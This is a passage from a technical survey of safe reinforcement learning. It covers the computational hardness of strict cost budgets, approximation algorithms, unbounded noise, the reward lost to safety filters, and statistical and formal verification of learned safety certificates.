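where $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the chance that a random function with mean zero stays within $\zeta$ of zero. With $B = 1$, $\phi(\zeta) = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, two state variables require 3,284 models and four require about 3.6 million. The limit must also be tightened by $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2C_{\max}/\sigma_w$, where $T$ is now the episode length, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the noise level. For four variables, 100 steps, $C_{\max} = 1$ and $\sigma_w = 0.1$, keeping this adjustment below 1 requires a model accurate to five millionths. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in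 practice, but then the theorem no longer provides the guarantee.

SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training on the same two simulated systems, and it learned faster than ActSafe on the pendulum. Starting from recorded drives, Vignola and colleagues also used an ensemble of neural networks to train a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second. In three training runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within its limit on cost, defined as the kinetic energy lost in collisions with a tyre obstacle. That limit could still permit a light bump.

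Both guarantees cover the expected cost of an episode, not the cost of each step. A limit of zero would extend them to every step, as the first section showed, but the assumptions rule this out. Gaussian noise gives the system a small chance of entering any region, so if a region of states has a positive cost, every policy has a positive expected cost. SBSRL also requires an initial policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. Vignola and colleagues leave state-wise safety to future work.

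### Which knowledge buys which guarantee

| Knowledge before learning | Guarantee during learning |
|---|---|
| An exact simulator and a valid safety index | no violations |
| A safe route with slack, all possible next states, linear costs | every step within the limit, with high probability |
| A safe policy and a bound on the complexity of smooth dynamics | expected cost of every episode within the limit, with high probability |
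| Damage signals without false alarms, and the ability to sample any state | finite expected exposure |
| Finitely many states, and a fixed gap between safe and unsafe costs | total violation bounded, apart from logarithms |
| Linear costs and a safe but unknown action in every state | total violation grows as $\sqrt{K}$ |

A safe starting policy is often the easiest of these to obtain. Shi and colleagues suggest taking it from existing practice, even if it earns little reward. The assumptions about smoothness and linearity are harder to justify, because the agent can't fully check them from safe data. A world with smooth costs and one with a sudden danger just beyond the explored region produce the same observations until the agent goes there.

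## When the requirement makes the problem intractable or unsolvable

Even an agent that knows its environment exactly may be unable to meet an anytime constraint, the strict budget from the first section. Finding the best policy can take an impractical amount of computation, and in some environments no policy satisfies the budget.

When the constraint limits expected cost, a linear program finds the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Let $\rho_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The expected return $\sum \rho_t(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and the expected cost $\sum \rho_t(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ are both linear in $\rho$, and so are the equations that link one step's probabilities to the next.

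A strict budget does not fit this form. Two policies may have almost identical values of $\rho$, but the budget forbids one if it has even a one-in-a-billion chance of overspending and allows the other if it has no such chance. $\rho$ also omits how much the agent has already spent when it reaches a state.

### A policy that forgets what it has spent

McMahan and Zhu use a two-step example with a budget of 1 to show how much this missing information can matter. The first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent can rest, which earns and costs nothing, or work, which earns 100 and costs 1.

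An agent that remembers the first cost works only if that cost was 0, so its average reward is 50. An agent that forgets it works with the same probability whatever that cost was. If that probability is positive, the agent sometimes incurs a total cost of 2, which violates the constraint. It must therefore always rest, and it gets no reward. The loss from forgetting grows without limit as the reward for work increases.

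If the limit of 1 applies to the expected total instead, the forgetful agent can work half the time and earn 50, but its total reaches 2 in a quarter of all episodes. These violations stop only when the limit is lowered to 0.5, and the agent then earns nothing.

McMahan and Zhu's proof that violations under an expected-cost limit can be arbitrarily large needs a small correction. In their example, they raise the random first cost above the budget, but then no policy satisfies the strict budget. Making the risky action optional fixes this. Suppose an agent chooses once between resting and working, and working costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing. Working meets an expected-cost limit of 1 but can exceed it by 999, while resting satisfies the strict budget.

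### Packing a knapsack

The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. Suppose three items have values 6, 10 and 12 and weights 1, 2 and 3, and the limit is 5. The best choice is the second and third items, with a total value of 22.

A knapsack problem with three items and a capacity of 5 can be written as a decision problem with one state and three steps. At each step the agent takes or leaves the next item. Taking an item adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost, and the cost budget is 5. Every deterministic policy within budget corresponds to a set of items that fits in the knapsack, so an algorithm that finds the best such policy also solves the knapsack problem.

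McMahan and Zhu conclude that the problem is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions, and fixed whole-number rewards and costs. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in the length of its description.

Under a strict budget, some deterministic policy is always optimal, provided it can depend on past costs, so randomising does not help. If a randomised policy meets the budget, keeping only the best of the actions it might take in each situation gives a deterministic policy. This removes trajectories but adds none, so the highest possible cost cannot rise. The return cannot fall either, because the best of several values is at least their average.

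Under an expected-cost limit, randomising can raise the return. The agent can always take the first two items and add the third with probability 2/3. Its average weight is 5 and its average value is 24, but two thirds of its episodes weigh 6. The next table compares the two constraints:

| Budget | Best value, strict budget | Best value, expected-cost limit | Episodes over budget with the expected-cost limit |
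|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 50% |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | none |
| 4 | 18 | 20 | 33% |
| 4.99 | 18 | 23.96 | 66% |
| 5 | 22 | 24 | 67% |
| 6 | 28 | 28 | none |

Lowering the budget from 5 to 4.99 reduces the optimal value by 4 under a strict budget but by only 0.04 under an expected-cost limit. McMahan and Zhu prove that the optimal value under a strict budget changes continuously with the rewards but can jump when costs or budgets change. Small errors in the cost or budget data can therefore change the optimal value substantially. For example, if the second item actually weighs 2.001, the policy worth 22 exceeds the budget.

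### Two budgets at once

With a single budget, a program can at least find a feasible policy quickly by working backwards to minimise the worst possible total, but even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard when there are two budgets.

Suppose an agent receives the numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 in turn and must add each one to either of two totals, each with a budget of 15. The numbers add up to 30, so the agent must use up both budgets. It can do this by adding 7 and 8 to one total and 4, 5 and 6 to the other. In general, a feasible policy exists exactly when the numbers split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they do is NP-complete.

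McMahan and Zhu show that with two or more budgets, finding a feasible policy within any fixed distance of the best return is NP-hard. Accepting a lower return does not make the problem easier, because the policy must still be feasible.

### Listing only the totals that can occur

These results concern the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. McMahan and Zhu add the running total of costs to the state, as Sauté does with the remaining budget. They then remove every action that might exceed the budget at the current step, so they don't need penalties.

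The running total could in principle be any number. The program therefore starts with the initial state and a total of zero and works forwards. For each pair of state and total, it permits only actions whose cost is certain to fit in the budget, and it records every pair that can follow. It then works backwards through this list to find the best policy. For the knapsack with a budget of 5, it finds:

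| Before step | Possible totals | Best value still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 22, 12 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 12, 12, 12, 0 |

If the total is 3 before the third step, the last item does not fit, so the agent can gain no more value. At the first step, taking the item gives 6 + 12 = 18 and leaving it gives 22, so the agent leaves it.

The list can include dead ends, where the agent is within budget but every action might exceed it. The backward pass gives these a value of minus infinity, so the agent avoids them whenever it can. If every state has an action with no cost, there are no dead ends.

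The computing time is proportional to the largest number of different total costs possible at any step. With one budget, $H$ steps and costs of at most $k$ bits of precision, this number is at most $H \cdot 2^{k+1}$. For 100 steps and 8 bits, that is 51,200 totals. A second budget squares the bound, to 2.6 billion. If the possible costs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling at each step, every choice of actions gives a different total, so there are more than $10^{15}$ totals after 50 steps.

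The problem is therefore hard only when costs have many digits. Counts of damage or of unsafe steps have few digits, so the exact method works well for them. McMahan and Zhu also observe that their algorithm is polynomial in practice because real computers use fixed precision. This is of limited help, because with 32 bits and 100 steps the bound is about 860 billion totals.

### Going slightly over budget

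Rounding costs can shorten the list. To exceed the budget by at most $\varepsilon$, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$. Over $H$ steps, the rounded total is at most $\varepsilon$ below the true total. Every policy that stays within the budget under the true costs also does so under the rounded costs, so the resulting policy is at least as good as the best feasible policy.

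Suppose the three items weigh 1.04, 2.03 and 3.01. The last two together weigh 5.04, which exceeds the budget by 0.04, so the best strictly feasible value is 18. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the program rounds the weights to multiples of 0.1, giving 1, 2 and 3, and selects the last two items for a total value of 22.

With one budget, halving $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples the bound on computing time. The bound is polynomial only if no single cost is vastly larger than the budget. This condition is met automatically when all costs are positive, because the agent can never take an action that costs more than the budget. When some costs are negative, as with refuelling, the agent may be able to take such an action later without exceeding the budget, and the approximation itself can be NP-hard.

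If the agent must never exceed the real budget, the designer can run the same program with a budget of $B - \varepsilon$. But because the optimal value jumps, even a tiny cut in the budget can lower the result sharply. With the original weights of 1, 2 and 3, the program returns a value of 18 instead of 22 for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, because the best policy uses the entire budget.

McMahan and Zhu tested both versions on random knapsack problems with values and weights between 0 and 1. The first version achieves at least the best strictly feasible value and the second achieves at most that value, so a small gap between their values means that both are nearly optimal. With a tolerance of 10% of the budget, the gap was small even in the worst of ten trials.

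Their speed test is less informative. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximation took 2 seconds for 100 steps with a 10% tolerance and 0.0008 seconds with a 100% tolerance. But they tested the approximation with a budget of 100, which 100 steps costing less than 1 each cannot exceed. With the 100% tolerance, their formula also rounds every cost to zero, so costs don't affect the result.

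### Keeping the budget and giving up a little reward

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a better method for a single strict budget. The method satisfies the budget exactly, loses at most $\varepsilon$ of the best return, and runs in polynomial time if the rewards are not too large.

The method finds the smallest budget that achieves a given value, rather than the highest value within a given budget. In the knapsack, a value of 16 needs a budget of 3, 18 needs 4, 22 needs 5 and 28 needs 6. With a budget of 5, the highest achievable value is therefore 22. The program can now round the values and leave the costs exact, so rounding never causes a violation.

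Random transitions complicate this, because the program must choose how much value to require from each possible next state. Suppose the agent needs an expected value of 10, its action earns 2, and two next states are equally likely. The program can require 8 from both, or 16 from one and 0 from the other. It chooses the combination that needs the smallest budget. Finding that combination is itself similar to a knapsack problem, so the program processes one next state at a time and rounds the partial sums.

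The method also covers deterministic policies under an expected-cost limit. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, although the best randomised policy is easy to compute. Whether the best deterministic policy could be approximated efficiently had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

The result mainly shows what is possible in principle and is less useful as a practical algorithm. The bound on computing time is proportional to $H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^3$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this expression equals $2 \times 10^{15}$.

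### Several constraints and several agents

That method cannot handle a second constraint or a limit on the probability of violation. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) handles both by again allowing small violations of the limits. At each step, its algorithm chooses an artificial budget for every possible next state, much as the earlier method chose values. The resulting policy earns at least the best feasible return and exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$. For a limit on probability, the total cost exceeds $B + \varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta + \varepsilon$.

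The designer can combine different kinds of constraint, but each one greatly increases the computing time. For the small problem above, with costs also between 0 and 1, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{16}$ for one constraint and $2 \times 10^{29}$ for two. If the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of every limit can be NP-hard. This affects the claim that the method covers a limit on the expected running total at every step, because McMahan models that limit as one constraint per step, and the stated bound is no longer polynomial with that many constraints.

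The extension to continuous states also has a gap for strict budgets. It divides the states into small cells, and its error bound includes the cell width divided by the smallest positive probability of moving into a cell. If the next state has a smooth distribution, that probability shrinks with the cells, so a finer grid need not reduce the bound.

With several agents, each has its own budget, so the difficulty of having two budgets arises again. In *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) proves that finding any joint policy within all budgets is NP-hard, even for two players with opposed interests, one state and two joint actions. An agent also can't always tell by itself whether an action will keep it within budget, because the action's cost may depend on what the others do. The paper's algorithm works forwards as before, listing states with the agents' total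 costs, and then removes dead ends. It keeps a joint action only if every possible outcome is also kept, and it keeps an outcome if at least one joint action remains there. It can then look for an equilibrium in which no player can gain by changing its policy without breaking a budget.

Yu and colleagues, whose bounded penalty appeared in the section on safety budgets, use similar rounding in a 2026 algorithm for long-run average limits. They round the running excess to the nearest multiple of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Over $T$ steps, the rounding errors add up to at most $\sqrt{T}/2$, which is of the same order as the violation their method already allows.

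### Noise without a bound

All the methods for strict budgets assume that some policy can satisfy the budget. Random disturbances can make this false. Suppose a robot must stay between −1 and 1 on a line. At each step it can aim for any point, but Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts where it lands. The noise is unbounded, so every target carries some chance of landing outside the limits, and no policy is safe with probability one.

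Aiming for 0 at every step is the safest policy. Its chance of leaving the permitted range is:

| $\sigma$ | In one step | Within 1,000 steps | Within 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.5 \times 10^{-23}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-20}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| 0.2 | $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.057% | 44% |
| 0.25 | $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 6.1% | almost 100% |

The first robot is safe in practice and the third is not, but neither satisfies the almost-sure constraint, because a robot that runs forever leaves the range with probability one in all three cases.

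Gaussian noise in the costs also makes a budget impossible to guarantee. McMahan and Zhu's program permits an action only if its cost is certain to fit within the budget, so it would permit no action at the first step, however large the budget. Their approximation explicitly assumes that costs have an upper bound, so it does not apply, and neither does Sauté's theorem.

Noise can rule out a safe policy only if it affects the real state or cost. Gaussian sensor errors make learning harder but do not rule out a safe policy. If the noise does affect the state or cost, a safe policy may still exist if the disturbance stops in some state, for example when a robot parks and switches off its motors.

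### Three ways to repair the requirement

One repair is to assume that the noise never exceeds some bound $\bar w$. The robot is then safe if it aims for points at least $\bar w$ inside both limits. For $\sigma = 0.2$, the choice of bound has these effects:

| Assumed bound | Permitted targets | Chance that the noise exceeds the bound within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 93% |
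| 0.8 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 6.1% |
| 1.0 | 0 only | 0.057% |

Assuming a bound on the disturbance is the best repair if physics limits the disturbance, because the guarantee then holds with probability one. If the noise is Gaussian, the guarantee holds only while the noise stays within the assumed bound. The noise exceeds a larger bound less often, but a larger bound leaves the robot less freedom to pursue reward. Noise that exceeds the bound doesn't always cause a violation, since it may push the robot towards the centre.

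Relaxing the limit helps when noise is bounded but slightly too strong. If the noise can reach 1.1, no policy is certain to stay between −1 and 1, but aiming for 0 always keeps the robot between −1.1 and 1.1. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no finite relaxation is enough. A relaxed limit also caps only how far the agent can exceed the original limit, not how often it does so. Raising the knapsack's budget from 5 to 6 increases the best value from 22 to 28, but the agent then exceeds the original budget in every episode.

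The remaining option is to accept a small probability of violation. ASCPO's constraint on the mean and variance of the worst cost is meant to provide this kind of guarantee. The designer must also set the length of the run. With a permitted risk of 1%, the robot can run for about 17,500 steps if $\sigma = 0.2$ but only 158 if $\sigma = 0.25$. No risk limit below 100% can be met over an infinite run.

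A limit on probability controls how often the agent exceeds the budget but not by how much. McMahan and Zhu note that an agent that has already exceeded its budget has no reason to avoid further cost, because the episode already counts as a violation. McMahan's 2025 method lets a designer address this by combining constraints. In the knapsack, letting at most 1% of episodes exceed 5 and none exceed 6 would raise the best average value from 22 to 22.06. With Gaussian noise, the strict limit would again rule out every policy, so the designer could replace it with a second limit that allows a smaller probability. For example, the robot with $\sigma = 0.2$ could be allowed to leave the range from −1 to 1 in at most 1% of 1,000-step runs and the range from −1.5 to 1.5 in at most one run in a million.

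## How much reward per-step safety costs

A safe policy may earn less reward than an unsafe one, even when a program can find it. Part of the loss comes from the constraint itself, part from filters that block more than the constraint requires, and part from the effect of filtering on learning. Experiments often report only the total loss, so it is hard to tell how much of it a better method could recover.

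### Where the reward goes

Suppose a robot starts at one end of a row of seven cells along a wall, and its goal is at the other end. The robot must never enter the middle cell, which is a hazard, but it can go around through the rows above. At each step it moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stands still. Every step subtracts 1 from its return, and reaching the goal adds 20.

| Policy | Steps | Return |
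|---|---|---|
| Best route without a constraint, straight through the hazard | 6 | 14 |
| Best safe route, directly past the hazard | 8 | 12 |
| Best route if the filter also blocks the cells beside the hazard | 10 | 10 |
| Trained policy behind that filter | 13 | 7 |

The trained policy takes 13 steps because it still attempts three blocked moves per trip on average, and the filter makes the robot stand still each time. Let $J^*$, $J^*_{\text{safe}}$ and $J^*_{\text{filter}}$ be the three best returns and $J(\hat\pi)$ the trained policy's return. Then

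$$J^* - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{(J^* - J^*_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{constraint loss: } 2} + \underbrace{(J^*_{\text{safe}} - J^*_{\text{filter}})}_{\text{strictness loss: } 2} + \underbrace{(J^*_{\text{filter}} - J(\hat\pi))}_{\text{learning loss: } 3}.$$

No safe method can recover the constraint loss. A more permissive filter can reduce the strictness loss, and better training can reduce the learning loss.

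None of these losses can be negative, but filtered agents sometimes earn more than unfiltered ones because unfiltered agents have a learning loss too. If an unfiltered agent trained so badly that its return averaged 6, the filter would appear to add one unit of reward.

### A perfect filter keeps the best safe policy available

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not cause strictness loss. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions that always lead from $s$ to a state in the feasible set. A perfect filter $\phi$ always returns an action from $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and leaves actions already in that set unchanged.

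The proof compares two Bellman equations. Behind the filter, the agent can propose any action, but the robot can carry out exactly the actions in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$. For any value function $V$, therefore,

$$\max_a \left\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\right]\right\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \left\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,a\right]\right\}.$$

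The left side defines the best value with the filter on, and the right side defines the best value of any safe policy. With a discount factor below 1, each equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal. A trained policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return with the filter on is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return, as long as the same filter stays on at deployment.

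In the corridor, a perfect filter blocks only the move into the hazard, so the best return with this filter rises from 10 to 12. This is true whichever safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one. A stricter filter, such as one that also blocks cells far from the robot's route, does not lower the best return as long as it leaves an optimal safe action available in every state the best policy visits.

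Oh and colleagues assume bounded rewards, an environment that does not change over time, and episodes that start in the feasible set. If unbounded noise leaves the feasible set empty, as in the previous section, the theorem does not apply. A perfect filter also requires the exact feasible set, which grid methods can compute only for systems with few state variables.

They describe the separation between safety and performance as complete. That is right for the strictness loss, but the theorem does not remove the constraint loss because it compares the agent with the best safe policy. The learning loss disappears only if training approaches the optimum. The proof shows that an algorithm keeps its usual convergence guarantees with the filter in place, provided that conditions such as sufficient exploration still hold. Many algorithms have no guarantee of reaching the optimum even without a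 filter. In the earlier projection example, the policy stopped at the boundary although there was a better safe action inside it.

### Testing the theorem with imperfect filters

The experiments used a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. The car had 72 sensor readings in Goal and 40 in Circle. Both were too many for an exact filter, so Oh and colleagues built two approximations from learned reachability values.

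One filter checked the learned value and switched to a fallback policy if the value was too low. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came almost to a stop without a violation. This second filter is safe if the simulation is accurate, but it may reject an action from which a different policy could have stayed safe.

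The task policies were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. Over five training runs per task, the simulation filter had no violations. The value filter had some, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or CPO. On Goal, both filtered versions earned about as much reward as unfiltered SAC. On Circle, the simulation filter earned a clearly higher return than the value filter or unfiltered SAC.

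These results show that an imperfect filter can work well, but they don't measure how much reward is lost to the constraint. The circle lies entirely inside the wall, so the constraint takes away little or no reward. The unfiltered agent also had a reason to stay safe, because its episodes ended at the first violation. Its lower return on Circle must come from worse learning, since adding a filter can't raise the best possible return. The value filter had a further advantage because its threshold came from a search for high return and few violations on the same tasks.

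### Filters that block too much

Most provably safe filters permit only the actions that a program can verify as safe, which may be far fewer than all the safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues note that designers commonly approximate the set of safe actions with a convex set inside it, because convex sets are easy to describe and contain only one action closest to the one the agent proposes.

Suppose the safe actions form a disc of radius 1 and the reward equals the action's first component. The best safe action earns 1. If the filter permits only the largest axis-aligned square inside the disc, the best permitted action earns 0.71. In six dimensions, where the disc becomes a ball and the square a cube, the best permitted action earns 0.41. The loss would be zero if the best action were at the centre.

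In a humanoid walking test, FAITH, the learned filter of Zhang and colleagues, kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The strictest barrier filter kept only 86% at the same safety rate, so most of its lost return was avoidable.

In the tests of the implicit safe set algorithm, the constraint seems to have reduced reward more than the filter did. CPO, which had no filter and still violated the constraint, lost almost as much reward relative to plain PPO as the filtered agent did, so much of the loss probably came from avoiding the hazards.

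A filter can also make learning harder, because the agent never observes what a blocked action would have done, and aliasing can make an unsafe proposed action look as good as a safe one.

The choice of filter also affects which safe actions the agent tries. Suppose a new policy proposes values evenly between −1 and 1, but only those from −0.2 to 0.6 are safe. Projection moves 40% of its proposals to −0.2 and 20% to 0.6, so the agent takes one of these two boundary actions on 60% of its steps. Replacing unsafe proposals with random safe actions would spread those steps evenly over the safe range.

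### Replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that guarantee safety during both training and deployment. It sorts the 47 such works found among 620 search results into projection, masking and replacement. Replacement, which swaps an unsafe action for any verified one, was the most common.

They then compared all three on an inverted pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The quadrotor had six state variables and two controls, and had to hover at a fixed point despite bounded random disturbances. All methods used the same precomputed set of safe states. The program verified an action if every state the action could lead to was in that set.

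The experiments included ten training runs each for SAC, TD3, the discrete-action algorithm DQN (deep Q-network), and PPO with both continuous and discrete actions. The table shows quadrotor results from 30 test episodes for agents that learned from their proposed actions without a penalty. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages are the share of steps in which the filter changed the action.

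| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.15 |

With SAC, replacement earned −0.15 and intervened in 5% of steps, while projection earned −0.20 and intervened in 52%. The table omits masking's intervention rate because Krasowski and colleagues measured it by the size of the permitted set, which is not comparable to a share of steps.

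No filtered agent violated the constraint. Replacement gave the highest average reward, but projection was better with continuous PPO and masking was best with TD3. On the pendulum, most versions ended with similar rewards.

Replacement and projection both leave verified actions unchanged, so with continuous actions they have the same best possible return, and the differences between them come from learning. Continuous masking may also lose reward by excluding some safe actions, because this version required the permitted actions to form a box with the same centre as the full action range.

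Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable barrier or planning controller. Small numerical errors sometimes left their projection without a solution, so it needed a backup. Repeated projection also kept their quadrotor near the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remained.

It is unclear whether replacement actions should be random or come from a fixed fail-safe controller. On the quadrotor, the fail-safe controller did better with continuous PPO (−0.27, against −0.39 for random replacement) but worse with discrete PPO, TD3 and SAC. A cited study of energy management found the fail-safe controller better.

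The comparison with unfiltered agents is less informative. Unfiltered continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94% to 96% in the test and rewards between −0.86 and −0.90. They had failed at the task, so the gap does not measure how much reward the safety constraint takes away. Discrete PPO is a better comparison because it learned to hover without violations even when unfiltered. Without a filter, it earned −0.11, slightly more than with replacement and much more than with projection or masking. The hovering point is inside the safe set, so the constraint should reduce reward very little, and these differences mostly reflect learning.

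### Which action the agent should learn from

When a filter changes an action, the program can store the proposed action, the executed one or both. It can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. The next table shows the quadrotor results, averaged separately for PPO, which learns only from data collected by its latest policy, and for the off-policy algorithms TD3, DQN and SAC. The results labelled "Both" include the penalty.

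| Stored action | Replacement, PPO | Replacement, off-policy | Projection, PPO | Projection, off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | −0.26 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| Proposed, with penalty | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.29 | −0.15 |
| Executed | −0.43 | −0.13 | −0.44 | −0.15 |
| Both | −0.37 | −0.15 | −0.37 | −0.15 |

Storing only the executed action works badly with PPO, as it did in the OptLayer experiment. Off-policy algorithms don't assume that the current policy chose the stored actions, and with projection they did slightly better when they stored the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible and storing executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

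Penalizing unsafe proposals reduced projection's interventions from 46% to 2% of steps with discrete PPO, but only from 52% to 49% with SAC. In principle, the penalty doesn't change which safe policy is best, because that policy can avoid the penalty by proposing only permitted actions. But a policy that samples its actions will sometimes propose unsafe ones near the safety boundary. The penalty then pushes the policy away from the boundary, even if the best route runs along it. This may explain why penalties slightly lowered A2C's return in Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task.

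### When a filter speeds learning up

A filter helps most when violations end the episode and the reward comes late. If each exploratory step has a 5% chance of causing a violation, only 36% of unfiltered episodes last 20 steps and 5% last 60. With a filter that prevents violations, every episode can continue until the agent finds the reward. This fits the results of Dalal and colleagues on their spaceship tasks, where only the agent with a safety layer learned to reach the target.

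The benefit also depends on how often the agent would otherwise run into danger. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the simulation filter greatly sped up learning on Circle, where driving faster earns more reward but makes hitting the wall more likely. The filter made less difference on Goal, where the direct route often avoided the obstacles anyway.

Blocking unsafe actions leaves an agent fewer actions to explore. Krasowski and colleagues found in their benchmark that agents with unsafe actions blocked received more reward at the start of training than unrestricted agents, and converged about as fast or faster. However, they note that an unrestricted agent may sometimes learn more about how the system behaves, because it can try unsafe actions.

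A safety filter can help a task policy learn faster but still increase the total amount of training. Oh and colleagues compared the task policies after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, but the safety policy behind their filters had already trained for two million steps. For a single task, training the filter would take far more steps than it saves. The extra training makes sense if many tasks share the same filter, which they can do as long as the system and the constraint stay the same.

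## What the guarantees mean when costs and models are learned

Oh and colleagues' theorem requires a perfect filter, and most other proofs in earlier sections assume an exact model, a valid barrier or a correct cost. In practice, a trained network often replaces one or more of these, and researchers differ in what they claim as a result. Sootla and colleagues describe their trained policies as safe with probability one, and a later method for language models aims for responses that are safe "almost surely". Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about their learned filter, FAITH. They prove a result for a perfect filter but state that it "is not a guarantee for the deployed controller".

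A theorem can be correct and the system can still cause harm, for at least four reasons. Suppose a designer trains a barrier for the braking car, which needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s:

| Gap | What can go wrong | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The cost omits a real harm | The car stops in time, but the hard braking throws a standing passenger to the floor | Reports of harm that the cost does not measure |
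| The model is wrong | On a wet road the brakes reach 4 m/s² instead of 5, so a car that starts braking at 10 m hits the wall at 4.5 m/s | Measurements on real roads |
| The learned certificate is wrong somewhere | The barrier accepts a distance of 9.5 m, from which the car hits the wall at 2.2 m/s | A check that covers every state |
| Testing saw too few trajectories | 500 test drives happen to miss a failure that occurs in one drive out of 200 | More test drives |

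Closing one gap does not close the others. For example, a car that passes a million test drives on dry roads may still hit the wall on a wet road.

### What 500 clean runs can show

If each run independently has a violation with probability $p$, the chance of 500 runs without one is $(1-p)^{500}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006.$$

At any higher rate, more than 95% of such tests would contain at least one violation. The 0.6% bound given earlier for the Sauté tests, at 95% confidence, comes from this calculation and corresponds to an average of six violations per 1,000 runs.

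For large $n$, the bound after $n$ clean runs is close to $3/n$. FAITH's braking test had no violations in about 3,746 episodes from feasible starts, which gives a bound of 0.08%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and no finite number of runs can establish that the rate is zero.

The runs must also be independent and resemble those in deployment. The 500 pendulum episodes in the Sauté test came from five policies with 100 episodes each, so the bound for any one policy is 3%. The test provides even less evidence about the training method, because five good policies are compatible with a 45% chance that the next training run produces a bad one.

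### Checking a learned certificate everywhere

A network trained on samples can be wrong at states between them, so guaranteeing safety at all states requires a proof, which no number of test runs can replace. *ConDR* (2026) points out that neural reachability methods recover the exact value only if the training error vanishes over the whole domain. Errors in one direction make the controller too cautious, while errors in the other lead it to treat unsafe states as safe. *ConDR* therefore trains the network to err towards caution, so that its set of dangerous states should contain the true set. This reduces the risk but does not prove that the network errs towards caution everywhere.

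*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks a trained barrier $\psi$ against two conditions. The barrier must be negative in every unsafe state, and wherever it is zero or positive in the safe set, some allowed action must meet the barrier condition.

The program divides the state space into small regions, which are triangles if there are two state variables. In each region, it computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its gradient and the system's dynamics. It combines these into a lower bound on the margin by which the barrier condition holds. If this bound shows that both conditions hold throughout the region, the region passes. If the upper bound on the margin proves a violation, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise, the program splits the region along its longest edge and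 repeats the check on each part.

A simpler version with constant bounds shows why splitting helps. Suppose the margin is 0.2 at the centre of a region and can change by at most 3 per unit of distance. If the region extends 0.1 from its centre, the margin could fall to −0.1, so the check is inconclusive. If a smaller region with the same central margin extends only 0.05, the margin is at least 0.05 everywhere in it.

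Vertovec and colleagues tested six networks on systems with two to four state variables. They compared their program with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, and their program certified all six:

| Hidden layers | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
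| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no result given |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result given |

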